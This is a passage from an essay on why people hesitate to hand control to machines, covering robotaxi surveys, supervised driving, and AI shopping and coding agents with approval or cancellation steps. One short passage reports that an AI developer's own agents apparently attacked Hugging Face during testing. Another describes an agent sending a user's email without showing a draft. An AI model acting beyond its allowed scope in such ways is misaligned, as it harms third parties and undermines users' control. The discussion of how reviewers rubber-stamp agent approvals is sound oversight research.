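Mindell is right that people supervise both the rover and the car, and that the speed of supervision matters. But the rover's team can supervise slowly only because it has delegated the part of the job that has to be done quickly. In supervised automation, the machine steers, but the driver is still responsible for correcting it within seconds.

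### Mindell's forecast about cars

In 2015, Mindell predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind of automated car, for both technical and social reasons. He had Google's project in mind, and thought its cars would be more "brittle" than cars designed around a human driver because they would have to identify every nearby object correctly, use perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches.

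The technical part of this forecast now looks wrong. The cars from Google's project, now Waymo, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Mindell could fairly reply that Waymo still depends on people to map the streets in advance and decide where the cars may go. But those people are more like the rover's planners than like an airline pilot, and nobody in the car has to correct its steering.

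The forecast may still be right in a narrower sense, since supervised automation has sold widely while robotaxis work only in certain cities. Mindell also said that people aren't comfortable ceding control of driving to "a big, opaque corporation". Surveys find that most people are uneasy about riding in driverless cars, although robotaxis have plenty of passengers. His objection is partly about who takes control, so someone who shares it might object less to a driverless car run by a public body they trust.

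Mindell would prefer a car that does what he wants "and only when I want it to do it". His examples make this look easier than it is. Pilots and astronauts are highly trained, and a submersible's operators don't have to deal with road traffic. An ordinary driver has much less training, and if she lets the car steer on a motorway, she may have only a second or two to realise that she wants control back.

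## Passengers and supervising drivers as a test

A robotaxi passenger has no controls and no duty to watch the road, while a driver using supervised automation has both. The explanations therefore make different predictions about how people will feel in the two roles.

| Explanation | Robotaxi passenger | Driver with supervised automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Uneasy if she thinks the car drives worse than a person | Uneasy if she doubts that she and the system drive better together than she does alone |
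| Responsibility | At ease, because nobody will blame her for a crash | Uneasy, because she answers for the system's errors |
| Feedback | At ease, because she has nothing to correct | Uneasy, because she may have only seconds to correct an error |
| Control for its own sake | Uneasy, even in a very safe car | More at ease, because she can overrule the system |

The performance explanation can predict which role people will prefer only if we know how safe they believe each one is. A driver who expects to catch the system's mistakes will think supervised automation is safer than a robotaxi, even though takeover research suggests that she would often be too late.

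### People who have ridden and people who haven't

In the February survey by Pew Research Center, 40% of people who had already taken a driverless ride expected to feel extremely or very comfortable taking another, compared with 5% of everyone else. Only about 5% of adults had taken one, so the 40% figure is based on the answers of roughly 250 riders.

Two larger comparisons suggest the same thing. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), by the market research company JD Power, reports a survey of robotaxi riders, people who had seen robotaxis operating where they lived, and a national sample of 3,000 consumers. InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* gives the figures for all three groups.

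| Survey | What people said | Had ridden | Had not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident riding | 76% | 20% nationally, 34% in robotaxi cities |

The two 2026 surveys differ less than they appear to in the table. Overall, 23% of Pew's respondents were at least somewhat comfortable, compared with 25% of Batur and Pendyala's.

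Many people can evidently be comfortable without direct control, since robotaxi passengers can't steer. But the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders doesn't show that riding made people comfortable, because those who already like the idea are more likely to try it (self-selection). Batur and Pendyala found that younger and more educated people were more comfortable with the cars and more likely to have ridden in one. The share who had ridden was 12.8% among adults aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those aged 65 or over. It was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree. JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) describes riders as "new-tech adopters".

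Self-selection could conceivably explain all of Pew's gap. Out of every 100 adults, about two have ridden and are very comfortable, and about five are very comfortable but have not ridden. If riding changed nobody's mind, about 30% of very comfortable people would have ridden, compared with 3% of everyone else. That ninefold difference is large, but the difference in riding between the two age groups is larger.

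JD Power's figure of 34% for people who had seen robotaxis locally but never ridden in one suggests that riding doesn't explain the whole gap. Similarly, InsideEVs reports that 52% of consumers in areas served by Waymo thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Seeing the cars may have reassured these people, or companies may have launched in cities where people were already keen on them.

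In a survey by Cox Automotive, which sells services to car dealers, 83% of riders said their perception of autonomous vehicles had improved after riding in one, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*. The survey compares riders with their earlier selves, which removes some of the problem, but it relies on their memory of what they used to think. People who choose to try a robotaxi are also probably easier to win over than people who refuse.

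The share of riders in Cox's sample is also suspiciously high. Scripps News reports that 18% of Cox's respondents said they had used a robotaxi, compared with 5% in Pew's survey and 7% in Batur and Pendyala's. The Miami Herald gives a Gallup figure of about 10% for riding in any driverless car. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used such a service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Either Cox's sample had unusually many early adopters or some respondents misunderstood the question, so the 83% figure is a poor guide to how the wider public would react.

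Among the people in Cox's survey who had never ridden in a driverless car, 61% said they weren't comfortable riding in one, and 64% wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Most people still wanted the option of taking the wheel.

### Before and after a first ride

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by questioning them before and after they ride. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, did this with 30 people in Guangzhou, China, who had never been in an autonomous vehicle. Each rode about 15 kilometres on city streets in a commercial robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13).

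Each ride took 40 minutes and went smoothly, with two experimenters in the car. The study had no comparison group, and some of the rise may have come from participants answering the same questions twice for researchers who were obviously interested in robotaxis. All the participants were volunteers between 18 and 36.

Twenty of the participants had a driving licence. If people dislike giving up control, licence holders should trust the car less than people who couldn't have driven it. Wang and colleagues found no effect of having a licence, but with only ten non-drivers, the study could easily have missed one. Among the licence holders alone, the rise in trust fell just short of statistical significance. Willingness to use and pay for robotaxis rose among men but not women.

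In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 30 first-time passengers rated their trust every two minutes during the ride and explained any change. Trust fluctuated for 16 of them, rose steadily for 11, fell for one and stayed constant for two. The group closely matches the earlier one and may include the same people, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence.

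Passengers mostly gained trust when the car drove cautiously or handled heavy traffic. They lost trust when it made a move they couldn't understand, such as an odd lane change, or one that seemed dangerous, such as cutting across a bus. Nobody had to correct these mistakes or take responsibility for them. The passengers were judging how well the car drove, as the performance explanation predicts.

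They also wanted to see what the car had detected, though they couldn't act on it. One passenger trusted the car more when its screen displayed a motorcyclist who had just appeared. The same passenger described growing wary as traffic became complicated and looking at the screen again. So people may want feedback to reassure themselves that the machine is competent, even if they have no duty to correct it. Passengers in the study were probably more interested in the feedback than they would normally be, because they couldn't use their phones and had to keep talking about the ride.

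A good ride may change someone's opinion of one car without making them trust machines more in general. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), the average general propensity to trust automation among 28 people was 3.24 before two drives and 3.37 afterwards. This change was small compared with the differences between participants.

A randomised trial could measure the effect of riding without self-selection. Suppose a company offers free rides to a random half of a group who have never ridden, and 40% of them accept. Nobody in the other half rides. Later, 33% of those offered rides are comfortable riding, compared with 21% of the other half. If the offer affects comfort only by getting people to ride, then riding raised the share who are comfortable by 30 percentage points among those who accepted (the 12-point difference divided by 0.4). The comparison has to include people who ignored the offer, because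 excluding them would bring back self-selection. Wang and colleagues recommend free first rides to attract customers, so a robotaxi company could run this trial as part of an ordinary promotion.

### Supervised and driverless cars compared by the same people

*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) comes closer to showing whether people would rather supervise, which surveys about robotaxis can't show. It uses an annual, nationally representative survey of about 2,000 people. The researchers showed respondents a video about the levels of driving automation, then asked which level they would be most comfortable with in their own car if cost were no barrier. The analysis covers licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of the subject.

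Drivers chose levels 2 and 3 most often. Depending on the year, 20% to 26% chose level 2 and 23% to 24% chose level 3. The share choosing level 2 grew over time.

A group of 316 drivers answered the question in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety publishes how many moved from each level to each other level, and the table's later column is calculated from those figures.

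| Level | Driver's job | Chose it in 2019 or 2020 | Chose it in 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Drive, with some help | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | Watch and stay in control | 24% | 32% |
| 3 | Take over when asked | 22% | 21% |
| 4 | None, under some conditions | 18% | 12% |
| 5 | None | 16% | 13% |

These drivers aren't necessarily representative. Many who first chose an extreme would have moved towards the middle just by answering carelessly, but that would have left the totals about the same, whereas they shifted towards supervised automation.

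The responsibility and feedback explanations don't easily account for this preference. A driver who moves from level 2 to level 4 no longer has to watch the road and, under a law like Britain's, is no longer responsible for how the car drives. Both explanations predict that drivers would welcome the change, yet more people chose level 2. Many of them must have known that people might rely too much on level 2 systems, because 44% of drivers in the 2025 survey were very or extremely concerned about this.

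Drivers may have this preference because they value control for its own sake, or because they expect the car to perform better. They also said that levels 2 and 3 would feel safest, and they trusted level 2 most to avoid a crash. In 2025, 81% were very or extremely worried about level 5 technology malfunctioning, compared with 47% for level 2, while 33% were worried about lack of control at level 2. Familiarity may also have contributed, since people can already buy level 2 cars. People choosing among six numbered levels they have only just learned about may also pick a middle one because it feels like a safe answer.

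Trust in levels 4 and 5 fell over the period, even though Waymo's crash record was good. AAA's researchers suspect that news coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and making illegal turns caused the decline. If so, people were responding to what they had heard about how robotaxis drive rather than to crash rates.

The same survey asked drivers about fully automated versions of vehicles that other people already drive. They were most comfortable with automated trains, and their comfort with these rose over time, while it fell for buses and taxis. Passengers have no more control on a bus than on a train, so the difference must come from something else, such as the simpler task of following rails.

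### Do people use supervised automation?

High sales of supervised automation do not necessarily mean that people like to share control, because a buyer may get the system without wanting it. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, most newer vehicles have both lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which together make a level 2 system.

The studies the foundation reviews suggest that drivers often switch these systems off or give up on them. The feedback explanation predicts this of people who find supervision stressful, but the research also points to distrust, personal driving style and hard-to-use systems as possible causes. Other drivers make the opposite mistake and do something else while the car steers, so they clearly aren't dreading having to take over.

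A few simulator studies have looked at how supervising drivers feel. In *Handing over the Keys*, 12 drivers tried an ordinary simulated car and one that took evasive action when it detected danger. In interviews, the drivers described a loss of agency and confidence, and difficulty switching between manual and automated control. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulator study of how switches of control affected 33 participants' sense of agency, perception of danger, trust in the car and agreement with its decisions to hand over control.

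Measuring agency and danger separately is useful. A driver who feels powerless in a car she considers safe may simply value control. If she feels in charge but frightened, the speed of the task is a more likely cause. A study of level 3 drivers can't show whether passengers feel the same, because all the drivers must be ready to take over.

### Taxis with and without a human driver

In YouGov's polls, most people preferred a taxi with a human driver to a driverless one, although they wouldn't have steered either.

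hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports a US poll that varied the offer.

| Offer | Would choose a human driver |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi or an ordinary taxi | 56% |
| The robotaxi is cheaper | 48% |
| The robotaxi is cheaper and guaranteed to be safe | 32% |

The guarantee had twice the effect of the lower price, which supports the performance explanation. But more than half of those who originally preferred a human driver seem to have still preferred one when offered both. Some presumably didn't believe the guarantee, since nobody can promise a perfectly safe journey. The rest must have had a reason other than the car's safety or their own direct control.

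Cox Automotive (2018) asked an older version of the question. The sample was 1,250 consumers who answered online, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2018). Of these, 68% said they would feel uncomfortable in a vehicle driven entirely by a computer, and 39% in one driven by a stranger. If the 39% measures everything people dislike about not driving, having a computer drive added 29 percentage points. The survey predates public robotaxi services, so few respondents could have used one.

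Passengers may also value a human driver for reasons that have little to do with driving. Batur and Pendyala found that 25% of people would be comfortable alone in a self-driving car, but only 16% would be comfortable sharing one with strangers. A driver who could deal with an unpleasant passenger might reassure people who are uncomfortable with sharing.

People are also more cautious when the journey puts someone they care about at risk. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 54% of 2,898 US vehicle owners reported high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, and 31% to carry children. The owners would have no controls in either case. The rule for delegating predicts this difference because an error could do much more harm with a child in the car.

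Responsibility for other people could also matter. Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017), in *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 14 people who had used an automated car in a simulator at Nissan's research centre. Several would have trusted the car with their own safety more readily than with the safety of friends, colleagues or family. One said he would turn the automation off if his partner were in the car. Stayton and colleagues conclude that being responsible for other people means being in command as well as keeping the risk low. A manufacturer's promise to pay damages wouldn't remove this responsibility, which is different from legal liability.

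### Stop buttons, steering wheels and remote assistants

Robotaxi companies could let a passenger intervene without making her supervise. A stop button gives her a little control, while a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who can help the car when it gets stuck, gives control to somebody else. If people value control for its own sake, the button should reassure them more. They should prefer the assistant if they worry about how the car handles emergencies, as 58% did in JD Power's 2026 survey.

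In surveys, most people say they want a way to take over. In Cox's 2018 survey, 84% thought people should always have the option to drive, and 16% would have been comfortable in a car without that option. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about three in four wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong.

Riders were just as likely as non-riders to want manual control, although they were about three times as likely to think AI-powered transport more reliable. If people wanted manual control only because they distrusted the technology, riders should have wanted it less. This is some of the best survey evidence that people value control separately from performance. However, the question was about a situation in which something had already gone wrong, so even people who fully trusted the technology might have wanted manual control.

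Respondents could also agree without giving anything up. The riders had all taken a trip in a driverless car, and probably few of them could have driven it themselves. Their wish for manual control wasn't strong enough to stop them from riding.

In a study by Stayton and colleagues, a simulated car stopped at roadworks and at the scene of an accident, where it had to cross a solid line to get past. Participants could take over and drive round at any time, or wait for a remote supervisor to send the car a new path. Their responses depended on the purpose of the journey and who else was in the car. The possibility of being watched by the supervisor also raised privacy concerns, so remote help could make some passengers less comfortable. The participants worked for a carmaker and knew they couldn't be hurt.

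Passengers on automated shuttles seem to like having a person nearby. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform for Research* describes an experiment by Prencipe and colleagues in which passengers wore a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain. They seemed relaxed, with no sign of raised stress, but in interviews they preferred to have an operator on board. One was there throughout, which may be why they were relaxed.

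None of these studies compared otherwise identical rides with and without a stop button or a remote assistant, so they can't show how much either would change passengers' comfort.

### What would separate the explanations

Drivers told AAA that they would rather have to supervise the car than lose the controls. This preference is evidence against responsibility and feedback as the main reasons for public reluctance. Both may still explain why some drivers switch off supervised automation, and a sense of responsibility for passengers may matter more than fear of a lawsuit.

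Expected performance fits more of the results than any other explanation. It explains why trust changes during a ride, why a guarantee of safety persuades some taxi passengers and why drivers choose the level of automation they think is safest. It doesn't explain why other passengers believe the guarantee and still want a human driver. A desire for control fits the popularity of level 2 and the persistent wish for a steering wheel, but it can't explain a preference between two taxis, because the passenger drives neither.

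An experiment could separate these motives by randomly assigning people to one of three roles in the same car, with the same crash record. Some would ride with no controls, some could take the wheel whenever they liked but wouldn't have to watch the road, and the rest would have to supervise the car. The researchers would ask each person for the lowest payment they would accept to make the trip.

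Suppose people ask for $10 to ride as pure passengers, $7 when they have the option to drive, and $12 when they must supervise. The option is then worth $3 to them, and the duty to supervise costs them $5. If a written promise to cover all their liability reduces the $12 to $8, responsibility accounts for $4 of that $5. The remaining $1 would include the effort of watching and the fear of having to react in time, and changing the length of the warning would help to distinguish the two.

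As in the quiz experiment, participants would also have to estimate their chances, here of a crash under each arrangement. Otherwise, the $3 might reflect only a belief that having a steering wheel makes the trip safer.

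## Approval and reversal in automated purchases as a test

Shopping is slow and physically harmless. If the feedback explanation is right, people should be willing to let software shop for them once they can approve each purchase or undo it. If they still refuse, they must have another reason.

### Direct manipulation or software agents

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate software themselves or delegate tasks to it. Shneiderman, who worked at the University of Maryland, later criticised the ten-level scale of automation. Maes led a group at the MIT Media Laboratory that built software agents.

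Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, every action is small and reversible, and the result appears within about a tenth of a second. One of his examples displayed thousands of films as dots on a chart and let people narrow them down with sliders. He argued that people who work this way notice things no programmer would think to look for. When his team plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders, odd lines appeared on the chart, which turned out to be groups of people arrested together in drug raids.

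His main concern was responsibility. He argued that people can answer for their decisions when they understand what the software is doing and can predict what it will do next. He thought talk of intelligent agents encouraged people to blame the computer. He also believed that users want to feel they did the job themselves.

Maes replied that people have too many tasks and too little training to do everything by hand. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she would leave the repair to a mechanic. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, traded second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and keep trying for two months. The price limit served much of the purpose of an approval step, since the agent could not sell the CD for less than $9.

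Maes doubted that agents would always be right, so she chose tasks in which errors would do little harm, such as suggesting web pages. She also agreed that users "must never feel out of control" and should be able to bypass the agent. She therefore disagreed with Shneiderman mostly about how much control people need to exercise, and less about whether they want any.

A minor accident at one of the debates shows why the timing of feedback matters. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the event, and almost all his pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the responsibility between himself, the photographer and the manufacturer. The photographer could easily have fixed the problem if he had seen it during the debate, but no one looked at the slides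 until afterward.

### Surveys that offer approval

Several surveys in 2026 asked whether people would let AI buy things with and without their approval. The Paypers reports a survey by Zeta, a marketing technology company, about buying holiday gifts within a budget. Coupons in the News' *Shoppers Are Skeptical About Letting AI Do Their Spending And Saving* reports one by YouGov about the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. Search Engine Journal's *Shoppers Let AI Shop But Want The Final Say, Data Shows* reports one by Samsung Ads, which sells television advertising.

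| Survey | Who answered | Would let AI buy without approval | Would let AI buy with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta | 2,000 US adults who use AI for shopping | 9% | A further 50% |
| Samsung Ads | 1,000 US adults who had bought holiday gifts in the past year | 13% | A further 37% |
| YouGov | Shoppers | 4% | 5% |

Approval makes a large difference in the Zeta and Samsung Ads surveys but hardly any in YouGov's. The samples explain part of this. Zeta surveyed only people who already use AI for shopping, whereas only a third of YouGov's shoppers were likely to use it even to find deals. If this third answered as Zeta's respondents did and everyone else refused, about 3% of YouGov's shoppers would accept unreviewed purchases, which is close to the actual 4%. Under the same assumptions, about 20% would accept purchases they could approve, but YouGov's figure is 5%, or 9% if respondents had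 to pick a single answer and the 4% who accept unreviewed purchases are added.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the questions. YouGov asked about comfort rather than permission. Zeta offered three arrangements, so anyone who disliked the extremes could choose the middle one. The remaining 40% of Zeta's respondents preferred to complete the purchase themselves.

YouGov also found that only 9% of respondents would be comfortable letting AI add items to their online basket. Adding an item doesn't commit a shopper to buying it, and she can remove it at any time, so a lack of time to correct mistakes can't explain the reluctance. Doubts about the AI's performance might explain it, because 80% thought they would probably find the best deals by searching shops' websites or apps themselves.

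In other polls, the answers depend heavily on the type of purchase. Wildfire Systems, a shopping rewards company, found that only 5% would trust AI to process a payment without their direct involvement, yet more than one in five were happy for it to buy groceries or household items without asking. ConsumerAffairs reports a survey by the marketing agency Croud in which 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving the individual purchase, though this could include people who would allow it only for small items such as a roll of kitchen paper.

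Zeta and Samsung Ads asked about holiday shopping, where many people want to choose a present themselves because the choice is part of the gift. The results may therefore understate how many people would let an agent buy detergent with their approval.

Payment details are another obstacle. In Zeta's survey, 77% would not give an AI agent their card details and address, although 59% would let AI buy gifts with or without approval. So at least 36% would let AI make the purchase but not give it those details. They may have imagined using a shop that already had their card. They may also fear theft, which an approval step can't prevent if the details leak.

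### Knowing who will put it right

Adyen, a payments company, asked British shoppers what mattered most before they would trust AI to make the final purchase. According to The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them*, 34% wanted to know who would be responsible if the wrong item arrived, 32% wanted to be able to review and cancel the purchase, and 32% wanted their payment information and data to be secure.

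With 2,000 respondents, a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the poll doesn't show that responsibility matters more than reversal. The two are also hard to separate in shopping. If the retailer is responsible for a wrong item, the customer can probably get her money back, which undoes most of the harm. Someone who asks who is responsible may want to avoid blame, or may just want to know where to return the item.

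An American poll suggests that approval isn't most people's main condition for letting AI make purchases. In Chain Store Age's *Artificial intelligence becomes mainstream shopping tool*, 34% of respondents worried about AI completing purchases without approval, but 45% worried about how it would collect or use their data. 28% said they would trust AI more if they could review and approve its decisions.

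### Approving before or cancelling afterwards

Shops already offer both kinds of check. Target says that customers who shop through its AI partners confirm their purchases. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the customer has set. It charges her usual card and gives her 24 hours to cancel. In a sense, she also approved the purchase when she set the price, much as Maes's student did with the CD.

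If a shopper always checks her messages, approval and cancellation let her catch the same mistakes. They differ when she misses the message, because only the cancellation window then lets the purchase go ahead. Let *G* be what she gains from a good purchase, with *m* and *L* standing for the agent's chance of error and the loss from one, as before. For a purchase she never looks at, she does better with the cancellation window if

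(1 − *m*)*G* > *mL*.

Suppose a shopper's purchasing agent is wrong 10% of the time. For discounted coffee that would save her $5 or waste $10, the expected saving is $4.50 and the expected waste is $1, so she should choose a cancellation window over an approval step. For a plane ticket that would save her $40 or waste $400, the expected saving is $36 and the expected waste is $40, so she should choose the approval step. If she reliably checks her messages and still insists on approving the coffee in advance, she must have some other reason. She may expect cancelling to be a nuisance, or she may want to make the decision herself.

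A cancellation window is useful only if people can cancel an action before it does harm. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI's own agents probably carried out the attack during testing, but OpenAI did not discover their role until 20 July. Software with no physical presence can therefore do damage before anyone reviews its actions.

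### An email sent without asking

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use an agent rather than imagine one, as people do in surveys. The students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, which can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures, including how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

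| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing the student a draft, and all 20 students objected, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that users regret an action they would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but thought it should still have waited for a person to review it, in case the student wanted to add or remove something.

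That student wanted a chance to correct the email before the agent sent it, as the feedback explanation predicts. The task was slow and physically harmless, but nobody can unsend an email to a professor. The students' ratings of how much supervision the agent needed did not differ significantly between tasks, so they seem to have wanted the agent to pause before sending, rather than wanting to watch it throughout.

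Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because actions were both irreversible and visible to other people, rather than because of high stakes alone. Their main comparison is with the assignment check, which they classed as high-stakes and irreversible. But the agent only identified the right file and submitted nothing, so the student could still check the file before submitting it. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if the agent itself took a high-stakes action.

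Performance may also explain some of the lower trust, because students rated the email task as the least successful. It explains the wish for approval less well, since students had little wish to approve the schedule, which had the next-lowest success rating.

All the students did the tasks in the same order, and they knew the email would go to a test account. The version of OpenClaw they used never offered a preview, so the study shows that they wanted an approval step but not how much having one would have increased their willingness to delegate.

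### What people do with approval steps

Programmers provide the best evidence of how people behave when they can both approve a machine's actions and reverse them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

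Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, people give up approval fairly readily once they know they can correct the agent in other ways. This is hard to explain if they mainly valued making each decision themselves.

However, people who reach hundreds of sessions liked the agent enough to continue, so experience may not have caused all of the change. Experienced users may also give it different tasks. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions may not mean that users are paying closer attention. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in showing that people can use it safely with fewer approvals.

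In independent data on coding sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent even less often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but objected to its response after about 46% of prompts. They mostly waited for the result and then asked for changes. This suits software because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

Agents may need advance approval for only a small share of their actions. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If an agent asked permission only for those, it would ask about once every 125 actions. However, Claude may have misclassified some of the actions, and one irreversible mistake can matter more than thousands of harmless edits.

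When agents do ask for approval, people nearly always give it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports a 93% approval rate for Claude Code. The figure is hard to interpret because people may be considering requests carefully and finding most of them sensible, or they may be approving them without reading them.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second habit. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about approving its actions. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved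 something without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

Yet nearly two thirds of the same developers wanted the agent to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers called for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects in more than half of their responses. Most of the sample came from social media posts and referrals, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

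People may therefore want to be asked for approval even when they don't use it to catch mistakes. Similarly, in the experiments on adjustable algorithms, a very small say was enough to attract people. Or people may intend to check and then get bored. Either way, the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting incorrect proposals among ordinary ones to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking the planted ones before they take effect.

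### Testing approval without information

An experiment could separate people's wish to correct mistakes from their wish to be asked for approval. Participants would each get $60 to spend on household goods and could choose the items themselves or let an agent choose. They would all learn that the agent gets one item in ten wrong, and they would receive whatever was bought. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five versions of the agent.

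| Version | What the shopper can do | Could she correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing after setting the budget | No |
| Full approval | See every item, then change it or buy | Yes |
| Blind approval | Tap "buy" without seeing the items | No |
| Long cancellation | See the order and cancel any item within 24 hours | Yes |
| Short cancellation | See the order and cancel any item within ten seconds | Hardly ever |

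If people want timely correction, many more should use the agent with full approval or long cancellation, and the other two checks should make little difference. If they want to make the decision themselves, more should also use it with blind approval, even though that check can't improve the order. Suppose 20% use the agent with no check, 30% with blind approval, 60% with full approval and 55% with long cancellation. Of the 40 percentage points that full approval adds, about 10 would then come from being asked and the other 30 from being able to correct the order. The researchers would need roughly 300 people per version to reliably detect a difference as small as 10 points.

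Researchers could test the effect of responsibility by having participants shop for somebody else. The recipient would always get a refund for a wrong item, but would learn either that the agent had chosen it or that the participant had. If more people delegate when the agent gets the blame, responsibility affects delegation even with no money at stake.

The researchers should then run the experiment for several weeks and plant some obvious mistakes, such as cat food for a household without a cat. Participants who chose the agent because they could correct it should catch most of these mistakes. If they approve the cat food and still refuse to give up the approval step, they are getting something from that step other than a correct order.
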